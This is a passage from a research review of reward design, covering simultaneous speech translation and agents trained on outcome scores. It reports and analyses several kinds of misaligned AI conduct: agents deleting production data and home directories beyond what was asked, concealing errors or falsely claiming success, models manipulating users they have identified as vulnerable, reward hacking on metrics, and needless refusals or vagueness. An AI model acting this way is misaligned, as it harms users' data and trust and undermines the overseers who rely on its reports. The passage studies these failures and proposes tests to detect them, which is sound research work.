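*Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* also scores the translation chunk by chunk, against a reference divided into the same chunks. The model earns a reward for staying silent in chunks where the reference is silent. In the other chunks, it can earn four separate rewards, for producing output, translating well, keeping to the expected duration and using the right output format.

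This process feedback treats the reference's timing as correct. If the reference outputs "met" only after the source verb arrives, a model that correctly outputs it one chunk earlier loses the reward for silence. It may lose reward again in the next chunk, where the reference has "met" but the model has already output it. These rewards discourage risky guesses, but they also make it hard for the model to discover a better schedule than the reference's.

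*Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* first trains the model on per-chunk rewards, then adds rewards for the whole sequence. Per-chunk rewards guide the model's early attempts and are easier to optimize, while the sequence rewards cover delay that builds up over a long speech. The paper compares this two-stage training with training on each kind of reward alone. In the table, the human score is the share of the speaker's points that the translation conveyed.

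| Rewards | Chinese to English: human score | Average lagging | English to Chinese: human score | Average lagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per chunk only | 70% | 2.62 | 76% | 3.16 |
| Whole sequence only | 67% | 2.20 | 72% | 2.69 |
| Per chunk, then both | 71% | 2.30 | 76% | 2.78 |

Sequence rewards alone made the system faster but less accurate, while per-chunk rewards alone left it slow. The two-stage version kept most of the speed without the loss of accuracy. From English to Chinese, the model trained only on sequence rewards was the fastest of the three and scored highest on the automatic measures, BLEURT and COMET, but it had the lowest human score.

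Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, use a simpler reward for their system, Hibiki-Zero, which translates several European languages into English. Let $\hat{y}_t$ be the text the system has produced by time $t$, and $y_t$ the reference translation of every sentence the speaker has started by then. With $T$ as the end of the run, the reward at time $t$ is

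$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{y}_t, y_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{y}_T, y_T).$$

The first term scores the partial translation and the second scores the finished one. There is no separate term for delay. Because $y_t$ includes the whole current sentence, a system that has already produced more of the right words gets a higher score. Halfway through the Bush sentence, "President Bush met with" matches more of the reference than "President Bush". A wrong verb lowers the match both then and at the end.

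The training program calculates this reward after every eight source words and normalises it across four attempts. Each decision receives the sum of the rewards that come after it, so a word written near the end gets no credit for a good partial translation earlier on. A single score for the whole run would give it that credit.

Labiausse and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.10 to 0.65. Lower values, which give less weight to the finished translation, reduced the delay with a limited loss of quality. They chose 0.4 for the final system.

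This is the closest any of these papers comes to directly testing outcome against process feedback, but changing $\alpha$ also changes how much the system is rewarded for speed, because only the partial scores reward speaking early. At $\alpha = 1$, which Labiausse and colleagues didn't test, a system would lose no reward by waiting for the whole speech. The results therefore don't show how well outcome feedback would work if the final score included a penalty for delay.

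In their other experiments, giving process feedback after every word or every four words produced about the same results as giving it after every eight. The choice of reference mattered more. When they compared partial translations with the reference for the entire speech, quality improved but the delay grew. They think the comparison became too noisy, since every partial translation is missing most of the speech.

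Another experiment started from a model that had always waited for a sentence to end before translating it. Reinforcement learning reduced its delay to about 6 seconds, still much worse than the main system's. In earlier tests, training could not teach such a model to start translating a sentence before it ended, because none of the model's attempts began early. The main system's supervised examples had included random shorter delays, so some of its attempts began early and could earn a reward.

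Reinforcement learning can bring large gains when the starting model does make early attempts. Labiausse and colleagues added Italian with 850 hours of speech, and reinforcement learning cut the delay from 4.5 to 3.5 seconds and raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.1.

### Leaving speed out of the reward

Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *SimPOTrans*, don't reward speed at all. They start with a model that translates complete recordings into German, Chinese or Japanese, and use reinforcement learning to improve it at that task. In a second stage, they feed it English speech in two-second chunks, and it can add to the translation after each one. The reward comes once, for the whole trajectory:

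$$R = Q + 0.2\,R_{\text{order}} - 0.05\,P_{\text{rep}}.$$

$Q$ is the COMET score of the translated pieces joined together. $R_{\text{order}}$ is zero when the translation follows the source order closely and negative when it departs too far. $P_{\text{rep}}$ penalises each piece for repeating too much of the previous one. Repetition was the most common error at this stage, perhaps because the model had learned to translate all the input it had received so far.

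The length of the input chunks controls how quickly the system translates, so users can shorten them to get faster output without retraining the model. Training worked best with two-second chunks. One-second chunks gave the model too little context, and a model trained on three-second chunks performed poorly at low latency.

This reward allows the model to stay silent until the last chunk and then translate the whole sentence, which would probably give the best COMET score. On a set of scientific talks, it instead translated into German with a delay of 1.6 seconds, probably because it had learned before reinforcement learning to produce a translation whenever it received speech. Labiausse and colleagues found the reverse, that a model that always waited could not learn to start early.

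After training, the translations followed the source order more closely in all three languages. The order reward probably contributed to this, although adding it had mixed effects on quality. The repetition penalty helped more consistently, and the two together worked best.

Tan and colleagues also retrained HPO with the same data and language model as their own system, SimPOTrans. SimPOTrans scored better than the retrained HPO on COMET and MetricX at comparable delays in every language, but its BLEU scores were substantially lower.

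### Why BLEU fell

HPO's BLEU score also fell while its COMET score rose, as the table above shows. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise its MetricX score without translating better. They used Gemini, a general-purpose language model, to rate the Chinese translations, and the ratings supported their concern.

Tan and colleagues argue that the new translations are legitimate rewordings. In one of their examples, the original model's Chinese translation closely follows the reference and scores 54.2. The trained model's translation keeps the main meaning but follows the English order more closely, and it scores 30.8. The change could be an improvement if, as in Chen and colleagues' mountains example, the reference uses a word order that a simultaneous translator should avoid.

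Both explanations could be true of the same system. To support theirs, Tan and colleagues cite a rise in source order and good scores on MetricX, which was not part of their reward. But part of that reward was for source order itself, and MetricX gave "Yes, I understand. Thank you." an almost perfect score. A learned measure that has the same weaknesses as COMET would not reveal that a model had exploited them.

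In HPO's ablation, plain normalisation lowered BLEU by 3.4 points, and the sentence-level threshold recovered 2.3 of them while also improving COMET and reducing delay. Some of the lost BLEU probably reflected real faults, because if harmless rewording had caused the whole loss, there would be no obvious reason for a stricter quality rule to reverse most of it.

Hibiki-Zero trains on BLEU. On short French recordings, its speech scored higher than that of its predecessor, Hibiki, on BLEU (34.6 against 31.8) but slightly lower on COMET (80.3 against 81.5). The two models differ in many respects, and on long recordings Hibiki-Zero scored higher on both measures. Still, a system's score on the measure it trained with is weak evidence of quality.

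Human ratings of the sentences whose BLEU fell would help settle the question. Ouyang and colleagues did use human raters, but to choose among four possible quality rewards. MetricX came out best, although this does not show that it is hard to exploit.

### Learning when to write without changing the words

When the same training controls both a model's timing and its wording, the model can exploit a delay reward by adding or dropping words. CRESiST, the system that alternates speech and text in one sequence, separates the two. During training, Le and colleagues keep the translation's words fixed, and a small timing model only places them among the 400-millisecond chunks of speech. Every schedule contains the same words, so the model can't reduce the delay by adding or dropping any.

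A large language model then judges each schedule by how well it can predict the translation from the speech available at each point. If the schedule puts a word too early, the speech gives little support for it and its probability is low. The reward for speed is the expected number of words that the system will write in a row before it reads again:

$$\mathbb{E}[W] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-p_j),$$

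where $p_j$ is the probability of reading at step $j$ and $M$ is the longest allowed run. With $M = 2$ and write probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the expected run is $0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35$ words.

Prediction loss measures a guess differently than a score for the finished translation does. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the model gives "met" a probability of 0.8 and "spoke" 0.2, placing the verb early produces a loss of 0.22 in sentences about a meeting and 1.61 in sentences about a speech. If these endings occur in the same proportions, the average loss is 0.50, which training can weigh against the gain in speed. The loss reflects the risk of an error but not the harm it does, so confusing "met" with "spoke" counts the same as confusing "may" with "cannot" when the two choices are equally unpredictable.

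Le and colleagues tested the timing model, which is a complete but much smaller translation model, by having it translate alone. The table compares it with the full system on short recordings.

| Model | English to Chinese: COMET | Delay | Chinese to English: COMET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing model, before learning from the language model | 43.7 | 3.20 s | 55.5 | 2.29 s |
| Timing model, afterwards | 44.1 | 3.02 s | 55.1 | 1.52 s |
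| Full system | 80.5 | 1.78 s | 88.6 | 1.54 s |

In Chinese-to-English translation, the timing model learned to be almost exactly as fast as the full system, but its translations stayed much worse and often included invented names. A model can therefore learn when enough speech has arrived without being able to translate it well, although the timing transferred much less successfully in English-to-Chinese translation.

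They also applied HPO's reward to two starting models built on the same language model, one trained with ordinary supervised learning and the other with CRESiST. On English-to-Chinese conference talks, reinforcement learning raised the ordinary model's COMET score from 68.4 to 73.6 and cut its delay from 2.27 to 2.15 seconds. It raised the CRESiST model's score from 79.5 to 80.0 and cut its delay from 1.49 to 1.37 seconds. On a second set of talks, it raised the ordinary model's score from 66.2 to 69.7 and the CRESiST model's from 73.7 to 78.5, but slightly increased the CRESiST model's delay. On both sets, the choice of starting model affected the COMET score more than reinforcement learning did.

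### What the comparisons separate

The systems differ in what they score, how they reward speed, and which decisions receive the credit.

| Source | What training scores | Reward for speed | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The finished translation | Lag, down to a floor | The whole attempt |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Each sentence, then the average | Delay, if quality is high enough | The whole attempt |
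| Tan and colleagues | The finished translation | None | The whole attempt |
| *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* | Each chunk and the whole sequence | Reference timing and average wait | Individual steps |
| Labiausse and colleagues | Partial and finished translations | Higher scores for correct early words | Decisions before each score |
| Le and colleagues | The fixed translation under each schedule | Longer runs of writing | Timing decisions |

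HPO's ablation is the cleanest comparison because it keeps the starting model and the measures of quality and delay the same and changes only how the measures are combined. Applying the threshold to each sentence instead of the whole recording improved both quality and speed. This improvement came without finer credit assignment, because HPO averages the sentence scores and gives every word in the recording the same number.

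The comparisons of outcome and process feedback are harder to interpret. In *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0*, the per-chunk rewards train the model to copy the reference's timing, while the sequence rewards train it to be fast, so the two differ in what they reward as well as when. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained with both kinds from the start, so it doesn't show whether the order of training mattered.

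Tan and colleagues reran HPO with the same data and language model as SimPOTrans, but the two systems still differ in starting policy, training stages and reward. The rerun also trained HPO on short clips, although Ouyang and colleagues designed the method for long recordings with several sentences. SimPOTrans's better results show that a system can do well without a reward for speed, but not that removing that reward caused the improvement.

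Le and colleagues' test of two starting models comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting policy, but the models' training also differed. The ordinary model received 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on one language pair, while CRESiST received 700 steps on several pairs.

To isolate the effect of credit assignment, researchers would need to keep the scores the same and change only which decisions receive them. HPO would suit this test because it already has a quality and a delay score for every sentence. One version could give each sentence's score to the words in that sentence, while the other could keep spreading the average over the whole recording. *DuraS2ST* (2026) does something similar in non-simultaneous speech translation. It assigns credit to separate spans of the output because a penalty on the length of the speech can wrongly fall on the reasoning that the model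 wrote beforehand.

Even that test would measure only average quality and delay. Two systems could have the same averages while one guesses only when the evidence is strong and the other guesses often and happens to make up for its mistakes elsewhere. Telling them apart would require grouping early guesses by how likely they were to be right when the system made them, which none of these papers does.

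## Failures when early actions are judged only by the outcome

Most of the translation rewards in the previous section included some measure of delay, but developers often train and test software agents only on whether the finished job passes a check. An agent can then learn habits that help it pass the check but serve the user badly. Which habits the score rewards depends on what it leaves out, as the "met" payoffs show for $p = 0.8$.

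| What the score counts | Guess "met" | Wait | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no repair possible | 0.80 | 0.90 | Waiting |
| Everything, with repair | 0.94 | 0.90 | Guessing |
| Only the text after repair | 1.00 | 0.90 | Guessing, whatever $p$ is |
| Everything except delay, with no repair | 0.80 | 1.00 | Waiting, unless $p = 1$ |

Testing the same model before and after outcome training gives better evidence of whether that training caused a failure than observing only the finished model, but researchers have done this for only some of the failures below. A failure in a finished model could have other causes, because commercial models go through several kinds of training, and the *harness*, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, also affects what they do.

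### Guessing too early

An agent will always guess if waiting scores nothing. If "I don't know yet" scored 0 instead of 0.9, saying "met" would have a higher expected score at any probability above zero. Training on questions with known answers often works this way, because admitting ignorance scores the same as a wrong answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four language models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Training cut refusal rates by 80% or more in some cases, and afterwards the models refused at most 2% of the unanswerable problems written for the study. One problem asked which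 number someone had erased from a run of consecutive numbers, without giving enough information to work it out. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Because this experiment compared the same models before and after training, it shows that outcome training can both cause guessing and reduce it. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those, refusals rose to between 73% and 90% in three of the four models. The fourth, a small maths model, still refused only 1%. The other three also learned to refuse factual questions that had no answer. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to 5 points on four test sets, and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth that had only 40 problems.

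The new reward doesn't discourage every weak guess. Suppose a model assigns probability $u$ to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability $q$ if it were answerable. The expected reward is $u$ for refusing and $(1-u)q$ for answering. If the problem is clearly answerable but very hard, $u$ is close to zero, so a wild guess still has a higher expected reward than refusing. The model therefore learns to detect missing information, which is what an agent with an unfinished request needs, but not to refuse problems that are too difficult for it.

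In a conversation, the missing information usually arrives later. Laban and Hayashi divided complete instructions among several messages. One problem begins with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers just before it learns about the melting will give three hours, which fits everything it has read, but the right answer is five.

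The 15 models in the study scored 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. They kept about 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording did not cause most of the drop. In the coding and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Models could try again after a wrong attempt, and a correct one ended the conversation, but they still scored lower when they first attempted an answer early. However, the models chose when to answer, and they may have answered early on problems that were harder for other reasons.

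Newer models have improved only a little on this test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated it with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, although some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four of the tasks and delivered the pieces in a logical order instead of at random. GPT-5.2's score still fell from 92.7 to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7 to 60.8.

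Liu and colleagues argue that early guessing is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The original study gives little reason to blame rewards for correct answers in particular. Training for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 used such rewards heavily, yet these models kept 64% and 61% of their single-message scores, about average.

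Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain the information the model needs. This is true when the model answers early, but by the last message it has every requirement. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a request split across several messages as they would to the whole request at once. The models recovered 92 to 100% of their single-message performance.

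*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of routine operations task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied how clearly the request described the task. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with only 8.6% when the description was vaguest and fitted several objects.

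The agents could have asked which object the user meant, but how often they did varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another harness. The model was the same in both, so its training can't explain the difference.

Agents do better on unclear tasks when they ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that interacting with the user improved models' results on unclear software tasks by up to 74%. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about it. Most models recovered only part of the performance they had lost, but GPT-5.2 recovered all of it on one set of coding tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask useful questions before they start coding, so reinforcement learning can also discourage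 guessing.

Developers can detect premature guessing by giving a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether one necessary detail is present. If the model acts equally often on both, it is ignoring the fact that the detail is missing. Running the test before and after outcome-based training would show whether the training caused the behavior.

### Acting carelessly and repairing it later

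If the score counts only the repaired text, the translator should guess "met" even when that guess has a 0.05 probability of being right. But if a repaired mistake is actually worth 0.7, the guess is worth only 0.715 on average, well below the 0.9 for waiting.

Coding agents often learn under a similar score, because a developer can easily test the final version of a program but rarely judges every earlier version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning taught GPT-5-Codex to check its work by running tests repeatedly until they pass. Repeated attempts make sense in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a failure uses only a little computing time.

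The habit of acting without enough confidence is dangerous when the agent can't undo its mistakes. An agent needs more confidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm, so a careful agent should act less often in those cases.

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents behave differently when more is at stake by describing the same operation in two ways. One description placed it on a contained system, and the other on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and the agent could not undo it. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs with the first description and 64.0% with the second. They were also about as accurate in both. Of the runs in which they acted, 42.4% were correct and within bounds with the first description and 43.0% with the second.

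Only the wording of the request changed, so the agents may have missed the significance of a phrase that they would have understood from seeing a real system. Several of the models were also small. Ji and colleagues suspect that rewards for completing tasks produce this bias towards action, but they did not train any models to test this. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have a similar effect because it discards the size of a loss, but there is no evidence that it explains these results.

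A stricter test would remove the undo command in half the runs and tell the agent in each run whether a working one was available. An agent that relies on repair only when repair is possible should check more before acting in the runs without an undo command. The evaluator should also keep every version that a user or another program could have used, because colleagues may have downloaded broken versions before the final file was correct.

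### Hiding an error or building on it

Suppose the translator has said "met" and then hears that the president gave a speech. Correcting the verb earns 0.7. Saying nothing earns 1 if the evaluator misses the mistake and 0 if the evaluator catches it. If the evaluator detects a hidden mistake with probability $d$, saying nothing earns $1-d$ on average, so hiding pays when

$$1 - d > 0.7, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d < 0.3.$$

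If a repaired mistake scores $r$ and the evaluator catches a fraction $d$ of hidden mistakes, the translator scores higher on average by hiding a mistake when $d$ is below $1-r$. An evaluator who treats admitted errors harshly therefore makes hiding them more attractive. If a correction scored only 0.5, the translator would gain by staying silent if the evaluator caught fewer than half of all hidden mistakes.

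An agent can leave an error in place because it hasn't noticed it, rather than to hide it. Levelt's speakers left more than half of their wrong colour names uncorrected, although the right colour was in front of them. Language models also tend to build on their early mistakes. Laban and Hayashi found that answers in the divided conversations grew longer with each attempt. They also found that even the correct programs were 27% longer than those the models wrote from complete instructions. They think the models kept parts of earlier answers that rested on wrong assumptions.

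GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the full list of requirements at the start, but only 76.6 when the user repeated them all in a final message at the end of a conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation lowered the score. The model's own previous answers are a likely cause, though the conversation was also longer and more repetitive.

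Liu and colleagues offer the related explanation that when a user adds a detail without objecting to the previous answer, models often treat this as confirmation that the answer was right. To correct this, they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before passing it on. One of its rules was to assume that users are dissatisfied with any answer they haven't explicitly approved. The rewriting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9. A system that only retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised it to 56.5, so forgetting seems to be a small part of the problem.

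Errors can go unreported in long jobs too. Microsoft Research tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a set of document-editing tasks in 52 fields. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (ypyl, 2026) reports that after 20 consecutive edits, the best models had lost about 25% of the content on average without warning the user. Most of the loss came from rare but severe failures. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved nearly everything. Developers can check code by running it, so training on code would catch more errors than training on recipes or fiction. That may explain the Python result, but so may the large amount of Python that models have seen.

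None of these results shows that outcome training teaches models to conceal mistakes they have noticed. Such concealment is a recognised risk, and OpenAI listed falsely claiming to have completed a task among four risks specific to its coding agent, Codex. More recent training seems to have reduced a similar problem in Claude models. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any of its previous models to leave flawed code unreported.

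To tell whether an agent is hiding its mistakes or hasn't noticed them, an evaluator could plant an error in the agent's early work and vary how likely the agent is to be checked. An agent that hasn't noticed the error will report it equally rarely however likely a check is. If the agent reports it much more often when detection is likely, it has noticed the error and is responding to the incentive. The evaluator could also remove the model's own earlier replies from the conversation, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does in one version of its test. If the final answer then improves, the model was building on what it had already said.

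### Waiting too long or staying vague

When the score ignores delay, the translator gains by waiting whenever a verb is uncertain. It also gains by being vague if the evaluator checks only for false statements. The verb "appeared" would then score 1 instead of 0.85. A correct "met" also scores 1, so the translator would have no reason to be more precise.

A software agent that never acts will usually fail the final check, so endless waiting is likely only if stopping or asking earns its own reward. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on problems that lack a necessary fact. Asking for the fact earns the highest reward, and giving a formula with the unknown quantity left as a variable earns the next highest. This ranking makes sense for incomplete problems, but if a developer used it for complete requests, the model would earn more by asking a pointless question than by answering.

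*SeDT* (2026) notes that some models hedge with vague answers when a request is incomplete. Agents may also stop without asking anything. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini ended 25.7% of its runs in OpenCode with only a plan, a report or a trial run that changed nothing. Four of the five combinations tested acted in fewer than two thirds of the runs in which the request named the target exactly. Some of those requests were unclear in other ways, so the agents may have been right to stop, but a user can't clarify a request if the agent doesn't say what is unclear.

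*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It tested 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks, removing different kinds of information from the requests. Agents completed 77.0% of runs when they had all the information, but 13.8% when the request left out the goal. Most of the unfinished runs broke no rules. Across all the incomplete requests, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered their questions, so a run in which the agent asked and then waited counted as unfinished.

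There is little direct evidence that training on outcomes alone causes excessive waiting. Shi and colleagues' models became less accurate on solvable problems after learning to say "I don't know", and needless refusals may explain some of that loss. An agent trained on a score that ignores delay learns to wait only if it sometimes tries waiting during training, which may be why Tan and colleagues' system still translated promptly.

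An evaluator needs to know when the request first contained enough information, because the agent should wait until then but no longer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses a fixed rule to label 1,661 points in 423 conversations as underspecified or answerable. The user reveals one requirement at a time. In 21% of the conversations, the user gives all the necessary information early, so a model can't do well just by waiting for a few messages.

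Human reviewers found that the first version of the labels treated some details as necessary when they only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A model that answered before receiving such a detail would have appeared to be guessing, although it had enough information. The final version no longer requires those details, so the test can detect both early guesses and needless delays.

### Steering the user towards what the agent has done

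A software agent scored on users' final approval can raise its score by changing what they accept, because users react to what the agent does.

Suppose an assistant has booked a meeting for 3 pm and the user wanted 4 pm. As with the repaired verb, changing the booking earns 0.7. If the assistant instead persuades the user that 3 pm is better, it earns 1. If it tries and fails, it still has to change the booking, and the irritated user gives it 0.6. With a probability $s$ of success, persuasion pays when

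$$s + 0.6(1-s) > 0.7, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > 0.25.$$

If only 2% of users would give in, arguing with everyone would earn 0.608 on average, less than correcting the booking would. An assistant that could recognise those 2% would earn more by arguing with them and correcting the booking for everyone else.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this kind of targeting in language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. Average user ratings would hardly reveal such behaviour, because most users would never experience it.

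In these experiments, rewarding models for user approval taught them to manipulate users, though the users were simulated. The study did not examine agents defending their own earlier actions, and whether agents learn to manipulate users to protect an early commitment is still an open question.

An agent's influence can be helpful, as it was for the shoppers described earlier, who discovered which toothpaste they wanted only when the agent chose the wrong one. A test therefore has to distinguish helping people form a preference from talking them out of one. Researchers could ask users to write down what they want before the agent starts, then have the agent begin with an action chosen at random. If users who wrote "4 pm" often accept 3 pm when the agent books 3 pm first, the agent's action has changed their choice. Researchers could also compare an agent that defends its booking with one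 that only shows it, to measure how much of the change came from persuasion.

### Damage outside the final score

Training doesn't teach the agent to avoid harm that the final check doesn't cover, such as a leftover 3 pm booking. Training has caused this kind of damage in translation, where *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* left out content when it was rewarded only for short speech.

Huang and colleagues measured how much developers can miss by checking only whether software agents complete a task. When the request left out certain restrictions, such as which data the agent was allowed to use, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full information. They obeyed the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, and every completed run broke at least one. Agents could hardly be expected to follow rules they hadn't been told, but even when the request mentioned the restrictions unclearly, they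 completed 72.3% of runs and obeyed the rules in only 46.6%. A developer who looked only at completion would have seen little difference between these agents and fully informed ones.

Asking would probably not have prevented most of these violations. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had then performed as well as it did with full information. The share of successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, because agents seldom asked about rules they did not know existed.

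Some tasks make it easier to do damage. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded the scope of the request in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the task was to change one contained object, such as a branch or a file. The figure was 59.8% for tasks that controlled how software was deployed and how traffic reached it, and 77.2% for tasks involving shared infrastructure. A small change to a shared setting can affect many services outside the request.

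Several agents have destroyed real data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The freeze was already in place, so missing information does not explain the deletion.

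In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible confession that doesn't reflect why it acted. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. Railway had required no confirmation and stored the backups with the live data, and the agent had broad access.

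More deletions followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac home directory during a cleanup task (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated a handful of such reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox. The model then tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake.

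The clearest example of damage that a score based only on the requested task would miss comes from the developer Joey Kudish. He said that Sol finished the task correctly, then began a cleanup nobody had asked for and deleted files from the home directory. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Kudish recovered them from backups.

OpenAI had seen signs of this problem before the release. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In OpenAI's internal simulations, Sol behaved destructively in 0.019% of cases, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. This description fits an agent that has learned to value completion too highly, but neither the system card's figures nor the incidents show which part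 of training was responsible.

A 0.019% rate of destructive behaviour is about one case in 5,300. A training update based on a thousand runs would usually include no examples of it, so even a heavy penalty would rarely apply. A model that handles millions of jobs can still harm many people at this rate.

Training can also make agents less destructive. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during the run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company then added a simulated user to training who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions are substantially rarer in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7.

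Ji and colleagues compared the whole test environment before and after each run to find damage that a completion check would miss. For every task, they listed in advance what the agent should change and what it must leave alone, so a program could detect violations without using another model as a judge. The comparison would catch the extra 3 pm booking and the deleted home directory, but it would miss effects outside the recorded environment, such as other people changing their plans.

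## Changing the reward or the available actions

Many of the failures in the previous section happened because the score left something out. Developers can score more of the agent's steps, judge steps without looking at the result, penalize the agent for damage, or give it safer options than acting at once or waiting. Each change can cause a new failure.

### Scoring every turn

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to handle customer service for an online shop, with another model playing the customer. At the end of each conversation, a program compared the agent's changes to the shop's database with the correct ones and gave a reward of 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise. Training with GRPO helped the agent solve more tasks, but the agent also became overconfident and cancelled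 orders without confirming with the customer.

A conversation could last 30 turns, so a final score of 0 doesn't show that the missing confirmation was the problem. If the customer did want to cancel, the agent scores 1 whether or not it confirmed first. An agent that understands the customer 95% of the time therefore benefits from confirming in only one conversation out of twenty.

A *process reward model* scores individual steps. Developers often train one on steps that people have labelled, but Tan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score each turn instead. Given the whole conversation and the correct database changes, it scores each turn −1, 0 or 1. It can give −1 to only one turn, for a major error such as a mistaken, irreversible cancellation. Success is worth 10 points, good turns add at most 5 more, and a major error subtracts 5.

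| Training | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved in all of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| GRPO, final score only | 51.3% | 27.0% |
| GRPO with turn scores | 53.9% | 30.4% |
| GRPO with turn scores and maths problems | 57.4% | 33.9% |

The maths problems were meant to keep the model checking its reasoning. Adding them without the turn scores made little difference. When the customer spoke instead of typing, turn scores raised a speech model's success rate from 34.8% to 37.4%.

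The judge scored individual turns, but GRPO summed the scores and applied the total to the whole conversation. Tan and colleagues also tried PPO with each score placed at the end of its turn, but this did worse than PPO without turn scores. They suspect that this version relied too heavily on the judge being right about every turn. The turn scores probably helped GRPO by distinguishing between failed conversations, since one with a major error now scored lower than one without.

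The judge can also fail to penalize acting without confirmation. If the agent cancels without asking and the customer happened to want the cancellation, the database change is correct, so the judge may well give that turn a 1. A developer who wants the agent to confirm should have the judge check for the confirmation itself.

In TRCA, Zhang and colleagues have a language model write a checklist of the useful findings, completed operations and invalid actions for each type of task before training starts. One part of the reward counts only conditions that the agent has not met before, so the agent earns nothing from this part for repeating a search. The checklist gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails, but it can make the agent neglect anything missing from the list.

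### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding step rewards can change which policy scores highest. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward never does. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives their formula for the extra reward when the agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

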